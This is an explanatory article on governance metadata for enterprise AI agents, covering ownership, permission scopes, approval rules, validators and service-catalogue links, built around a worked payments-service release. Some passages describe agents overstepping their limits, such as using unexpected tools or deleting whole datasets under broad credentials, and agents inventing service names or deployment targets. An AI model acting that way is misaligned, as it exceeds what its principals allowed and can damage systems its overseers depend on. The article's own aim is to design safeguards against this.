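# Governance metadata for enterprise AI agents: ownership, permissions and service bindings

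## What must an AI agent know before it acts for an organisation?

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in an organisation's systems. It might open a support ticket, query a database, change a line of code or send a message, sometimes with nobody watching. Before it does any of this on the organisation's behalf it needs some facts that lie outside the task itself: who owns the system in question, what the agent may do there, and under which conditions. Governance metadata is the name for those facts once someone has stored them as fields that software can read. (Metadata in general is data that describes something else, as a library card describes a book.)

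Employees need the same facts, but they learn many of them from colleagues as they work, which an agent doesn't do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now treats this gap in knowledge partly as a security problem. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and take action "with limited human supervision". Companies could use them to manage calendars, analyse security data, or develop and deploy software.

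### How an agent acts, and what it reads

A language model only produces text. To change anything in the world, it needs a host, the program that runs commands for it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. The host shows the model a set of tool definitions. The model then writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The host executes the request and returns the result, which may alter what the model does next. Surapani and colleagues count both looking up a customer's record and deleting it as tool calls. They think both need authorisation, though a mistaken deletion does far more harm than a mistaken lookup.

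A study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools that AI agents can call in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers created these tools between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share were for taking actions.

An agent acts through tools and gets its instructions from knowledge artefacts, which are stored items that explain how to do something. Examples are policy pages on the company wiki and runbooks, which are the step-by-step procedures that an operations team follows for recurring jobs. People wrote these for other people, but more recently they have begun to write for agents directly, mostly in two formats.

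One source of this knowledge is the context file, which a coding agent reads at the start of a session. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, a "README for agents" used by more than 60,000 open-source projects, according to its website. An AGENTS.md file is plain text with no required fields. It can include build commands, testing instructions, deployment steps, or "anything you'd tell a new teammate".

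The other is the skill, a folder that an agent loads only when a task needs it. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, containing a name and description followed by free-text instructions; scripts and reference documents are optional. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of each available skill. It reads the rest of a skill if a task matches the description.

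Neither format requires recording an owner, a permission or a service name. The skill format has an optional field where authors can add them, since it accepts any labels and values.

### A request to release the payments service

*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper from the internet company Yahoo, uses an instruction to release version 2.3.1 of the payments service as an example of a job that an agent must split into smaller steps. The request is routine for a long-standing member of the payments team, but it doesn't specify much of what an agent would need to know if it had only that sentence and a set of tools.

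The agent has to find out which system the instruction refers to, since a large company may run several with "payments" in the name, and which team owns it. It also needs to know whether it is allowed to release that system for this particular engineer, who could belong to the payments team or be a contractor on another project without permission to change it. The instruction also omits the environment, meaning a separate running copy of the system. Staging is a copy for rehearsal, and production is the one customers use. Other services, such as checkout or refunds, may depend on this one and break along with it. The agent also needs to know whom to tell if the release goes wrong.

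A company would normally have a runbook for releasing a new version of a service. It might say to check that the automated tests have passed, send a small share of traffic to the new version, watch the error rate for ten minutes, then switch everyone over and notify the team. An experienced employee can follow it because they already know what it leaves out, such as which cluster of machines is production, who "the team" is, and that the refunds service often fails when payments changes. Bakal argues that a procedure which omits the owning team, the target environment or the affected downstream services may be enough for a person who can infer them from experience, but not for an agent. In Bakal's account, the agent guesses at deployment targets and makes up service names, a person corrects it, and it tries again. Each round uses up more of the limited text the model can take into account,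 which makes the next attempt worse.

Bakal offers this as an explanation of how agents fail and does not count how often they do, so it is best read as a plausible mechanism. The runbook suits experienced employees, but Bakal points out that a new engineer lacks the same facts as the agent and needs weeks or months to learn them. Bakal also writes that an agent, unlike a human developer, "must act on context as given", which is not quite right. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, notes that MCP includes a mechanism called elicitation, which lets an agent request further input from a person partway through a task. Our agent could use it to ask which environment the engineer meant.

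An agent can reasonably ask the engineer to fill an occasional gap, but asking is a poor way to get the same six facts at every release. An agent with a plausible guess may not recognise that it needs to ask, and the engineer may not know which services depend on payments either. NIST is also concerned that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

Several of those facts would already be in a service catalogue, which is an organisation's register of its software services and their owners, lifecycle stages and dependencies. In Bakal's procedure for an agent to deploy a service, the agent's first step is to look up the service in the catalogue and verify that the requester has permission to deploy it.

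### Knowing how, being able, having permission

That first step mixes technical ability with permission, which the runbook does not separate. The runbook explains how to carry out the release. To do it, the agent also needs a deployment tool and a credential (a password, key or access token) that the production systems accept. Someone with authority over the payments service decides whether the agent has permission.

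An agent can easily have some of these and lack others. It may know exactly how gradual releases work but have no credential for the payments cluster, in which case nothing happens and nobody is harmed. It is more worrying when someone in a hurry gives the agent a key that opens every cluster in the company, because the agent can then make releases to the payments cluster although nobody decided that it should. NIST says long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working. It also warns that an agent with broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected it to use, and may delete entire datasets or codebases as a result. A similar problem arises when an employee runs an agent under their own account, because the agent can then do whatever the employee can.

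*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, therefore treats the user's access and the agent's access separately. The system has to establish the user's identity and role, what authority the user has delegated, what the agent itself may do, and which actions it must escalate. In the payments case, the engineer might well be allowed to release the service while the agent is cleared only for staging.

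Security engineers draw a related distinction between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which settles whether to allow it. A valid credential establishes identity, but Surapani and colleagues stress that its holder may still lack authority for a specific request. For agents, they write that "the model proposes", meaning that a model's choice to call a tool is an input to the authorisation decision, which another part of the system must make. Bakal, writing about documentation, similarly holds that a correct action in a company must also be permissible.

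An agent needs permission from its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the example, the principal is the engineer. The idea is much older than language models. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) state in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a NIST publication for US federal agencies, that a computer must act only on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to take that action. The term has since broadened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows the "originating principal" to be another piece of software, and Surapani and colleagues apply the term to everyone and everything whose authority bears on a tool call, including the tool itself. This broader meaning also covers the company deploying the agent, whose policy may forbid something the engineer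 asks for.

The standard security rule for permissions is least privilege, which means that an actor should hold only the permissions its task requires. An administrator can list these in advance for an ordinary program that runs the same steps every night, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. If the release goes well, the agent needs only one deployment tool, but if something goes wrong, it also has to read logs, restore the previous version and page an engineer. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

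### Two ways to write the rules

Organisations mostly express permissions in one of two ways, both of which predate AI agents. In role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator defines roles, gives each a set of privileges, and assigns people to them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a manager, who can open different files from an analyst. A company could likewise create a "deployer" role and let only its members release software. RBAC is simple to run, but it works badly for rules that depend on several facts at once. If deployers may release payments software only during working hours, and only when they belong to the owning team, the administrator ends up creating a separate role for each combination, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

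Attribute-based access control (ABAC) checks each request against a written policy, using the attributes of the requester and of the thing requested, the operation, and surrounding conditions such as the time of day. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department next week has the required attributes and gets access without anyone editing the rule. RBAC is in some ways a special case of ABAC in which the only attribute is the role. A policy for the payments service might allow a release if the engineer belongs to the owning team, the agent has clearance for production, the tests have passed and the time is between nine and four.

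Such a rule is only as reliable as the records behind it. Software cannot check whether the engineer belongs to the owning team if no field names that team. Recording who owns the payments service gives people someone to contact, and it also helps show whose rules apply, because the owners of a resource have the authority to set the policy on who may do what to it, as Hu and colleagues explain.

### Four things that metadata can describe

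The fields describe four different things (the agent, the knowledge artefact, the tool, and the service or data the agent acts on), so in practice they are not all kept in one file.

Surapani and colleagues propose a registration record for each agent, with a unique identifier, an owner, an operator, and lists of the environments, users and tools that the organisation allows it. The record would also include the model the agent runs on, whether it may create further agents, and when it needs a person's approval. There is no settled list, and in early 2026 Booth and colleagues were still asking what metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that metadata should be permanent or last only as long as a task.

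Metadata about a knowledge artefact records who maintains the document, which version is current and whether agents may use it. This information matters because a release procedure can be clear and complete but two years out of date. *ContextNest* (2026) proposes a software layer that determines these details before any text reaches an agent.

A blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) sets out four yes-or-no labels for tools: whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The defaults are pessimistic, so a tool without labels counts as one that might make destructive changes. But the labels are hints from the tool's supplier, who may be mistaken or lying. They also describe the tool in general, so a deployment tool carries the same label whether it is about to replace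 the payments service or a minor one.

Metadata about the service distinguishes those two cases. The sample entry in *Descriptor Format of Catalog Entities*, the documentation for the widely used service catalogue Backstage, describes a website called "artist-web". It lists the site's lifecycle stage as production, its owner as the artist relations team, and the larger system of public websites it belongs to. Data can have similar fields, such as how confidential it is or how long the company must keep it.

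The word "owner" turns up in several of these records and means something different in each. A platform team may maintain the release procedure, another group may operate the agent, and the payments team owns the service. An agent that reads the owner of the procedure as the owner of the service will report a failed release to the wrong people. For the payments release, the answers would be spread about like this:

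| Question | Where the answer could sit |
|---|---|
| Which system is "the payments service"? | The service's catalogue entry |
| Who owns it? | The catalogue entry again, and not the owner field of the procedure |
| May this agent release it for this engineer? | The agent's record, the engineer's role or team, and the owning team's access rules, read together |
| Which environment? | The engineer's request, or the skill if it covers only one |
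| What else could break? | The dependencies in the catalogue |
| Whom should the agent tell if it fails? | A contact or on-call rota for the owning team |

A service binding joins these records through a machine-readable link from a knowledge artefact to the service, environment and tools that its instructions act on. Without one, the agent has to pick the catalogue entry that most resembles the engineer's words, and it could pick the wrong one because a company may well have both a "payments-api" and a "payments-web".

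## Which governance metadata can a knowledge artefact carry?

The skill that contains the release procedure is a natural place for a service binding. The skill format has no agreed field for a binding, an owner or an approval rule, so skill authors have to invent their own or adopt a proposal such as the Atomic Knowledge Unit (AKU), which Bakal designed for use inside companies.

### The fields in a skill

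A skill's one required file, SKILL.md, opens with a short block of labelled values. Agent Skills defines six fields for the opening block:

| Field | Required? | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| description | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| license | No | The name of a licence, or of a file that contains it |
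| compatibility | No | Up to 500 characters on what the skill needs in order to run, such as a software package or internet access |
| metadata | No | Any other labels, each with a text value |
| allowed-tools | No | Tools with approval in advance (experimental) |

Only the metadata field has room for an owner or a service name. An author could write "owner: payments-team" and "service: payments-api" there, and the file would still be valid. But the specification doesn't define whether "owner" means the team that wrote the skill or the team that runs the service, or which catalogue the service name comes from. A colleague might use the label "maintained-by" instead, and a program that searches for "owner" would miss it. The specification's only advice on labels is to make them "reasonably unique" so that they don't clash.

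The values are also plain text. If five other services depend on payments, the author has to put all five names in one string, and every program that reads the string needs code to split it. Agent Skills offers a tool that checks whether the opening block is valid, but a skill with no owner passes.

In *Agent Skills*, a post on a personal software blog, Willison (2025) called the specification "heavily under-specified" and gave the metadata field as an example. Bakal regards the short list of required fields as a deliberate choice that helped more than thirty AI agent providers adopt the format. Both can be right, though a compulsory service tier would be a nuisance to someone who publishes a skill for filling in PDF forms.

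Only Anthropic, the AI company that created the format, could add an official owner field. It still controls the specification, according to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO). People propose changes in a GitHub discussion thread, and the project has no technical charter or release schedule.

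The two required fields, name and description, also have limits. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills and found that 58.73% shared a name with at least one other. Nearly all of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents, so a name alone does not reliably identify a skill. An agent sees only names and descriptions at startup, so an environment recorded in the metadata field cannot help it choose between a skill for staging releases and one for production releases. The skill's author has to put the word "production" in the description too.

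### From skill to Atomic Knowledge Unit

An AKU is a skill that covers a single action inside a company and has seven components. The intent declaration sets out what the skill does and when an agent should load it. It extends the name and description with conditions that software can match exactly, such as a request to deploy a service from the catalogue. Procedural knowledge is the sequence of steps and the things the agent must not do. In Bakal's deployment example, the agent must not skip the trial on a small share of traffic, even if the change looks minor. Tool bindings connect each step to a specific tool and specify how to call it, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of the company's systems "check the tests" refers to.

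Organisational metadata includes the team that owns the service, the environment and the other services that the action affects. Governance constraints specify who may carry out the action and under which conditions. Continuation paths link the skill to another skill after a success, a fallback after a failure, or a person when the agent should hand over. The last component is a set of scripts, called validators, that check whether the agent has met its conditions.

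The ordinary skill format already has a place for some of these components. The procedure goes in the body of the file, validators go in the scripts folder, and organisational metadata gives fixed meanings to labels that authors could already add. The format has no equivalent for governance constraints or continuation paths.

Bakal calls the unit atomic partly because it covers exactly one action. This rule is sensible because it lets a team rewrite its rollback procedure without touching its release procedure. Bakal also claims that removing any component makes the agent worse at the action, which is harder to accept. A code-formatting skill hardly needs an on-call contact, and some of the 87 skills Bakal's team deployed at Yahoo had no validators. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026), a rival proposal for enterprise skills, lets skill writers omit fields that a low-risk task doesn't need. This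 seems more realistic, because people have to write and maintain every field.

### Fields that limit what the agent may do

Bakal describes four main kinds of governance field. One is permission scope, which lists the resources that a skill may read, change, create or delete. For example, a skill that replaces a database password may write to the company's secrets store and read its service register, but may not touch application data. An agent with broad access could use the same credentials for many tasks. The scope limits them to what one procedure needs, provided that a program checks each tool call against the list. Bakal assigns this check to the runtime, the software that runs the agent.

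An approval workflow determines whether the agent may continue alone. In another of Bakal's examples, an agent may add machines to a database cluster by itself in staging but needs a person's confirmation in production. The field can also specify whether the agent stops or works on other tasks while it waits for an answer. A company can also require approval only when the risk passes a threshold.

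Audit requirements determine which events the runtime records, in how much detail and in which system. A summary may be enough for a skill that formats code, but an investigator may later need every step of a production release, with its inputs and results.

Compliance tags show which laws or policies apply to an artefact. A tag for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, could trigger extra rules on handling personal data. A tag for SOX, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate financial reporting, could mean that two people must authorise a change to a financial system. Each tag is only a label, so someone still has to write the rule that tells software how to respond to it.

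The deployment example adds two simpler constraints: the requester must hold a certain role, and the release must happen during a change window, the hours when the company permits changes to its live systems.

### Fields that describe the organisation

The organisational fields affect a wider range of decisions. The values below are invented for the payments service.

| Field | Example | Decision it changes |
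|---|---|---|
| Owning team | Payments | Whom the agent consults about the service and tells about the release |
| Service tier | Tier 1 (critical) | Whether the agent needs approval, and how much risk it may take |
| On-call contact | This week's duty engineer | Whom the agent pages if something breaks |
| Service-level agreement (a promise about performance) | 99.9% availability | When to make a change, and how long to keep retrying after an error |
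| Environment | Production | Whether the agent may use this skill here at all |
| Data classification | Confidential | What the agent may copy into a log or message |
| Cost centre | Payments engineering | Which budget pays for the agent's work |
| Catalogue link | payments-api | Which system the other fields describe |

Service tier probably matters most to the release, because the approval rule depends on it. The cost centre doesn't affect how the agent releases anything, but the finance department will want it afterwards.

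Bakal defines team ownership inconsistently. One part of the paper assigns it to the team that maintains the affected service, and another to the team that wrote and maintains the skill. These are often different teams, so a record needs two fields. It helps to call the skill's team "maintainer" and keep "owner" for the service's team.

Most fields in the table describe the service, and the author of a skill does not have to type them in. In Bakal's deployment example, the agent looks up the owner in the catalogue each time it runs the procedure. The same skill can then work for hundreds of services, and nobody has to edit it when a service changes owner. But the skill depends on the catalogue, and a wrong entry there will give every skill that uses it the wrong information.

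Bakal's lists omit one useful field, the review date. GW OSPO describes a skill from Syracuse University that draws up research grant budgets using salary caps and overhead rates, which change from time to time. If nobody updates the skill, it will keep producing budgets that look fine but follow outdated rules. GW OSPO argues that anyone who publishes such a skill should name a maintainer and a review schedule at the same time. A release procedure needs a review date for the same reason.

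### Rules that a script can check

If a rule is written as a sentence, such as "release only on weekdays between 09:00 and 16:00 UTC", the agent has to check the time and apply the rule itself. A validator is a small program that does this check and returns pass or fail. It always gives the same result for the same inputs, and it can log that result. Authors can write validators as ordinary scripts or use a policy tool such as Open Policy Agent.

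Bakal distinguishes three kinds of validator by when they run. A pre-execution validator checks a condition before the agent acts, such as whether the change window is open. A post-execution validator checks the result, such as whether the newly released service is healthy. An invariant validator runs throughout the action. During a release, it could check that the agent is changing only one service and stop the job if a second one starts to change.

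A failed check before a release only delays it, but if a health check fails afterwards, customers may already have seen errors. A post-execution validator is therefore much more useful when the agent can undo its action. Bakal's deployment example includes a check that the team can restore the old version, but runs it after the release. It would be better to run this check first, so that the company learns of any problem before it needs to restore the old version.

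Validators also work only for conditions that someone can write as a test. A script can check whether all the tests have passed, but not whether the new version looks oddly large for a minor fix. Bakal accepts that new kinds of risk and some trade-offs need human judgement. The share of rules that validators cover helps Bakal place each skill on a "governance gradient", which runs from actions an agent may take alone to those a person must approve. Putting a script in a skill's folder also doesn't guarantee that anything will run it.

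### A record for the payments release

The record below adapts Bakal's "Deploy Microservice" example to the payments service. The labels are invented because Bakal's version uses short paragraphs under headings. The tool names and the limits on errors and response times are also invented.

```
name:           release-payments-api
description:    Release a new version of payments-api to production.
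maintainer:     developer platform team
review by:      1 March 2027

service:        payments-api (catalogue entry)
environment:    production
from catalogue: owner, tier, on-call contact, dependent services

role needed:    deployer, for the engineer and for the agent
approval:       on-call payments engineer, if tier is 1 or missing
change window:  weekdays 09:00-16:00 UTC, from start to finish
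may change:     payments-api only
log:            every step, with inputs and results
limits:         1% errors, half-second response time

steps and tools
  1. Find the service in the catalogue.         catalogue.find
  2. Check both roles.                          access.check
  3. Check the test results for this version.   tests.status
  4. Check the change calendar.                 calendar.check
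  5. Ask for approval if the rule requires it.  approvals.request
  6. Send 5% of traffic to the new version.     deploy.canary
  7. Watch errors and delays for 10 minutes.    metrics.read
  8. Within limits: send all traffic to it.     deploy.promote
     Over a limit: load the rollback skill.
  9. Tell the owning team.                      messages.send

validators
  before:  roles, tests, window, approval, old version available
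  during:  no change to any other service
  after:   service healthy

what next
  success:            verification skill
  failure:            rollback skill
  permission denied:  payments team lead
```

Suppose the engineer asks for version 2.3.1 at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. The agent loads this skill because the description matches the request, then looks up payments-api in the catalogue. The entry lists the owner, the tier and the engineer on call. If there is no entry, the agent stops because it has no reliable way to find those facts.

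The role check comes next. Bakal's example requires deployment permission for the "requesting agent/user" but doesn't specify whose role counts. The record above requires both the agent and the user to have the role. If either lacks it, the agent refers the request to the team lead and does not seek access another way.

The agent then confirms that the tests and the security scan passed for version 2.3.1, not just for an earlier version. It also checks the change calendar. Bakal's example includes both a calendar check and fixed hours, which can conflict. For example, a company might ban all changes in the week before Christmas, and the fixed hours would not reflect that. The record also has to specify whether the whole release must fit inside the window, because a release that begins at 15:55 will still be in its trial period when the window closes at 16:00. Here the whole release must fit,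 and at 14:00 there is plenty of time.

Payments is a tier 1 service, so the agent asks the on-call payments engineer for approval and waits. Bakal's version also requires human approval for tier 1 services, but only in its list of governance constraints. None of the seven procedure steps or five validators covers it, so an agent following the steps in order would go from checking the calendar to the release without asking for approval. Bakal's version also does not specify who must approve. The adapted record makes approval a separate step, with a named approver and a script that checks for their answer.

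Once the engineer approves, the agent begins a canary release, sending 5% of requests to version 2.3.1 for ten minutes while the rest stay on the old version. During this time, it watches the error rate and response time. If either exceeds its limit, the agent loads the rollback skill and restores the old version. Otherwise, it moves all traffic to the new version, runs the health check and messages the payments team.

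### What happens when a field is missing

Suppose nobody has filled in the tier for payments-api. Under a simpler rule, "ask for approval if the tier is 1", the agent would release this critical service without approval, because an empty value is not equal to 1. The tests would have passed and the window would be open, so no validator would block the release, and the log would show it as normal. The record therefore requires approval when the tier "is 1 or missing". MCP's defaults for unlabelled tools are similarly cautious.

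A missing service name can do even more harm. The agent might choose payments-web, the site where customers manage their cards, and look up that service's tier, owner and test results instead. All the checks could then pass because the agent ran them on the wrong service.

Other gaps show only when something goes wrong. If a faulty version has reached 5% of customers and there is no link to the rollback skill, the agent has to improvise a rollback. If the contact is missing, the engineer who asked for a release notices nothing unusual when it succeeds, but the payments team may not hear of it until refunds stop working.

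A link can also be present but broken. If someone renames the rollback skill, the release skill will point to nothing, and the agent will encounter the broken link during a failed release. Bakal recommends that every change to a skill trigger automatic checks for broken links and for loops in which two skills keep sending the agent back to each other. Skills often share names, so a name can also lead to the wrong skill. Jia and colleagues recommend recording the source and version of everything a skill depends on, with separate entries for other skills, software packages and outside services.

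### Runbooks, playbooks and tool definitions

Companies already write down procedures and automate them. To show what an AKU adds, the table compares it with a runbook, a playbook for Ansible (a widely used program for automating work on servers) and an MCP tool definition. Much of the table follows Bakal's own comparison.

| | AKU | Runbook | Ansible playbook | MCP tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
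| Who or what uses it | An agent | A person | An automation program | An agent and its host |
| Procedure | Steps for the agent to follow | Prose | Tasks for the program to run | None, only a single call |
| Owner and service | Set fields | Varies | Groups of machines | No field |
| Approval rules | Set fields | In the prose, if anywhere | Very limited | No field |
| Checks | Validators | The reader's judgement | Partial | The format of inputs and results |
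| What comes next | Links to other skills | "See also" | Links to other automation | None |

A runbook can contain the sentence "get the duty manager's approval first", and an agent can read it, so Bakal's comparison is too harsh in marking governance as absent from runbooks. But a program can't reliably find that sentence among the others, so nobody can search a thousand runbooks for the ones that lack an approval rule. Set fields make this a simple query.

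An Ansible playbook is more predictable than an AKU because a program executes it as written, whereas an agent might skip or misread a step in an AKU. A playbook is therefore safer when the steps never vary, and an AKU can list one as the tool for a step. The agent would then decide whether and when to release, and use the playbook to carry out the release.

Tool definitions can carry much less governance metadata. The definition in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) can hold a name, a title, a description, icons, formats for inputs and results, and labels describing the tool's behaviour. It has no field for an owner, an approver or a service tier. For a deployment tool, the input format could require a version number and an environment, and the server could reject a call that lacked them. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the recommendation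 is the same for a weather lookup as for a release of payments software. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so a tool binding should identify the server as well as the tool.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for AI agents, distinguishes skills from tools more formally. It defines a skill as four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that chooses the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which other software can call it. A tool has an interface but makes no decisions of its own. An AKU has rough counterparts to all four parts, but the four do not include ownership or approval. *SoK* treats the governance of a skill separately, through its origin, how far the organisation trusts it, and whether it runs in isolation from other systems. These measures address a different danger from Bakal's fields. They help keep out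 malicious skills, but a skill written in good faith by a trusted colleague can still release the payments service without anyone's approval.

### Competing sets of fields

Liu proposes fourteen fields for enterprise skills, which partly overlap with Bakal's. Both include fields for permissions, points where a person must confirm, and handing work over. Liu adds the inputs a task needs and their privacy level, the evidence the agent must have for its claims, and the form of the finished output. These suit skills for office work such as reviewing a contract or following up a sale, where the main risk is that an agent promises a discount nobody has agreed to. Liu's list has no field for an owning team, a service tier or a catalogue entry. Its verification field also differs from a validator because the agent checks its own work before finishing.

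The fields also sit in different places. Liu keeps the opening block of the file small and turns the fields into headings in the main text. To test whether the headings themselves help, Liu gave eight models the same fifteen invented tasks with differently written skills, and had other models score the results. Skills with the headings scored slightly higher than plain skills with similar information on six models and slightly lower on two. The largest gap was 0.081 points, and every average was above 4.8. So an agent seems to write about equally well from fields and from good prose. The better argument for fields is that reviewers and programs can find them, and Liu draws a similar conclusion.

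*SkillsVote* (2026) describes a third set, focused on what a skill needs to run. It records where the skill may write, what privileges it assumes, how far it depends on outside services, and which command-line tools and MCP servers it uses. An AI agent fills in this profile and gives its reasons, which saves the skill's author some work. But the profile is a model's estimate of what the skill needs, and the company still has to decide what the skill may do.

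As a result, the limit on what a skill may change is part of its "blast radius" in Bakal's scheme, falls under "Permissions" in Liu's and is labelled "write_scope" in *SkillsVote*. Software that looks for one of these labels will miss the others. A company that wants its agents to use such fields has to choose its own labels, define the permitted values and reject skills that don't comply. Skills from outside will need the most work. Jia and colleagues found fields that could list dependencies in only 1.40% of public skills, although more than 30% of the skills depended on other skills, packages or services. Someone at the company would have to trace those dependencies and fill in the owner, the tier and the approval rule before an agent could safely use such a skill on the payments service.

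## How does an agent learn who owns a service and what an action will affect?

The release record for payments-api relies on the service catalogue for the owner, tier, on-call contact and dependents, so what the agent can learn depends on what the catalogue holds. Backstage is a good example of a catalogue because its documentation defines every field.

### Inside a catalogue entry

In Backstage, every entry has a kind. A component is a piece of software, such as a service or a website. An API is an interface that a component offers to other software, and a resource is infrastructure that a component needs, such as a database. Components and resources that work together form a system, and related systems form a domain. Teams and people have entries too, under the kinds "group" and "user".

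A team usually describes its service in a small text file in its code repository. For the payments service, the file might look like this:

```
apiVersion: backstage.io/v1alpha1
kind: Component
metadata:
  name: payments-api
  labels:
    example.com/tier: tier-1
  annotations:
    example.com/on-call: payments-rota
spec:
  type: service
  lifecycle: production
  owner: payments-team
  system: payments
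  providesApis:
    - payments-rest
  dependsOn:
    - resource:default/payments-db
```

Backstage requires every component to have a type, lifecycle and owner. The lifecycle is easy to misread, because "production" means that a component is established and maintained, not that it runs in the production environment. The component format has no field for the environment.

The tier and the on-call contact have no standard field either. The example adds the tier as a label and uses an annotation to point to an on-call schedule in another system. The company has to make up the names of both the label and the annotation. App Hub, Google Cloud's application register, has fixed values for criticality and environment, so a company doesn't have to define its own.

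Backstage defines the owner as the one team or person with ultimate responsibility for a component and the authority to develop it. But it warns that the field is mainly for display and is "not to be used by automated processes" for purposes such as assigning authorisation. The warning is sensible because the owner is one line in a text file. If access depended on that line, anyone who could edit the file could make their own team the owner and approve their own release. An agent can safely use the field to find whom to ask or notify. But a rule that only the owning team may release the service needs to rely on a record that fewer people can change.

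A service may also need more than one listed owner. App Hub has separate fields for the developers who write the software, the operators who keep it running and the business team that looks after its users. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020), which describes how Facebook managed its software, also notes that the owner for code review may differ from the owner for incident response. If version 2.3.1 starts failing, the agent needs to find whoever runs the service, who may not have written it.

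### Finding what else could break

Backstage turns the references in these files into relations, which come in pairs. If the refunds team's file lists payments-api as a dependency, Backstage also adds a link from the payments-api entry back to refunds, even if the payments team doesn't know that the refunds service exists.

The agent has to follow these links in the right direction. The dependsOn list in the payments file shows what payments needs, which is useful when the database fails. Before a release, the agent needs to find the services that rely on payments. Some of them may have declared a link to the payments API instead of the component. To find those, the agent has to go from the payments-api component to the API it provides, and then to the API's consumers. An agent that checks only component dependencies might find refunds and miss checkout. By repeating the full search for each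 service it finds, the agent can estimate the release's blast radius, the set of resources that the release could change or damage.

The estimate can be too large because it may include services that can tolerate the disruption. Refunds, for example, may queue its requests and cope with a ten-minute interruption. The estimate can also be too small, because a service whose team never declared its dependency won't appear. The links don't describe the action either, so restarting payments-api and changing its reply format produce the same list of dependents. The restart may cause only a short interruption, while the new format could break checkout until someone rewrites checkout to handle it.

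Backstage's *Creating the Catalog Graph* presents the catalogue as a way to capture how people think about their systems, not as an exhaustive inventory, and recommends linking entries to other tools for information that changes in real time. A release agent could therefore compare the declared dependents of payments-api with a log of the services that called it in the past week.

### Skills and MCP servers as catalogue entries

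A company can also put the agent's own materials in the catalogue. Backstage 1.51, released on 19 May 2026 according to Tuite in *Backstage Weekly · Issue 135*, introduced an entry kind called AiResource for skills and rules. According to Backstage's *AI in the Software Catalog*, every entry must have a type, a lifecycle stage and an owner, so each skill registered this way has a named team. A rule must also have a category and a reason. In one example, a rule stops AI tools from writing direct database queries, and the reason is that requests through the service layer leave an audit trail.

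The entry has an annotation that gives the location of the skill's source file, and the agent has to open that file to get the instructions. This saves the company from keeping two copies, but someone can rewrite the release procedure while the entry still shows the same owner and lifecycle stage.

"Owner" here means the team that maintains the skill, which for the release skill is the developer platform team. The entry has no field for the service the skill acts on. Its dependency field is for other AiResources, and its system field is for the system the skill belongs to. A company could add its own label with the value "payments-api", but it would need extra code to turn the label into a relation. Without that code, the payments team can't see on its service's page which skills can change the service.

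In August 2026 AiResource was still an alpha feature, according to the release notes in Backstage's *v1.54.0*, which added fields for a skill's licence, compatibility and allowed tools. Even with these additions, an entry covers only a small part of what Bakal puts in an AKU:

| AKU component | What an AiResource entry for a skill offers |
|---|---|
| Intent declaration | A description and some categories, but no exact conditions for loading the skill |
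| Procedural knowledge | A link to the source file |
| Tool bindings | A list of allowed tools, with no link from tools to steps |
| Organisational metadata | The skill's own maintainer, lifecycle stage and system, but nothing about the affected service |
| Governance constraints | No fields, though the skill can list a separate rule as a dependency |
| Continuation paths | No fields |
| Validators | No fields |

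MCP servers have their own type of entry under the API kind. Each entry records an owner, a lifecycle stage and at least one endpoint, the address where an agent can connect. An agent could learn from a deployment server's entry where to send requests and whom to contact if the server is down. The entry doesn't list the server's tools, so the agent has to get those from the server, along with any hints about which are destructive.

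### Writing the owner down or looking it up

Suppose the company reorganises and payments-api passes from the payments team to a new billing team. Changes like this are routine in a large company. Ahlgren and colleagues reported what appears to be about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines at Facebook. Some of these came from a drive to correct the records, so the normal rate was probably lower.

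The simplest design is to write "owner: payments-team" in the skill. Bakal recommends this kind of copying for procedures, with short summaries replacing references to outside material wherever possible so that the agent has less to fetch. Copying works well for the steps of a release, which don't change just because a different team takes over, but badly for the team's name, which does change.

A week after the handover, an engineer on the billing team asks the agent to release version 2.3.1. If the skill still names the payments team as the owner, the agent finds the right service and confirms that the tests passed, but then asks the payments team's on-call engineer for approval. That engineer has approved dozens of these releases and may well approve this one out of habit, despite no longer being responsible for the service. If the new version fails, the agent restores the old one and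 reports the failure to the payments team, so the billing team may hear nothing. Any check that the requester belongs to the owning team would reject the billing engineer and accept someone from payments. To fix this, somebody has to find every skill that names the old team, including the ones for rollbacks and password changes.

In the alternative design, the skill contains only a reference, "component:default/payments-api". The agent opens that entry, follows its ownership relation to the billing team, and uses the annotation to find billing's on-call schedule. The approval request and any failure report then go to the right people. The handover requires one edit to the service's file, which updates the owner and schedule for every skill that uses the reference.

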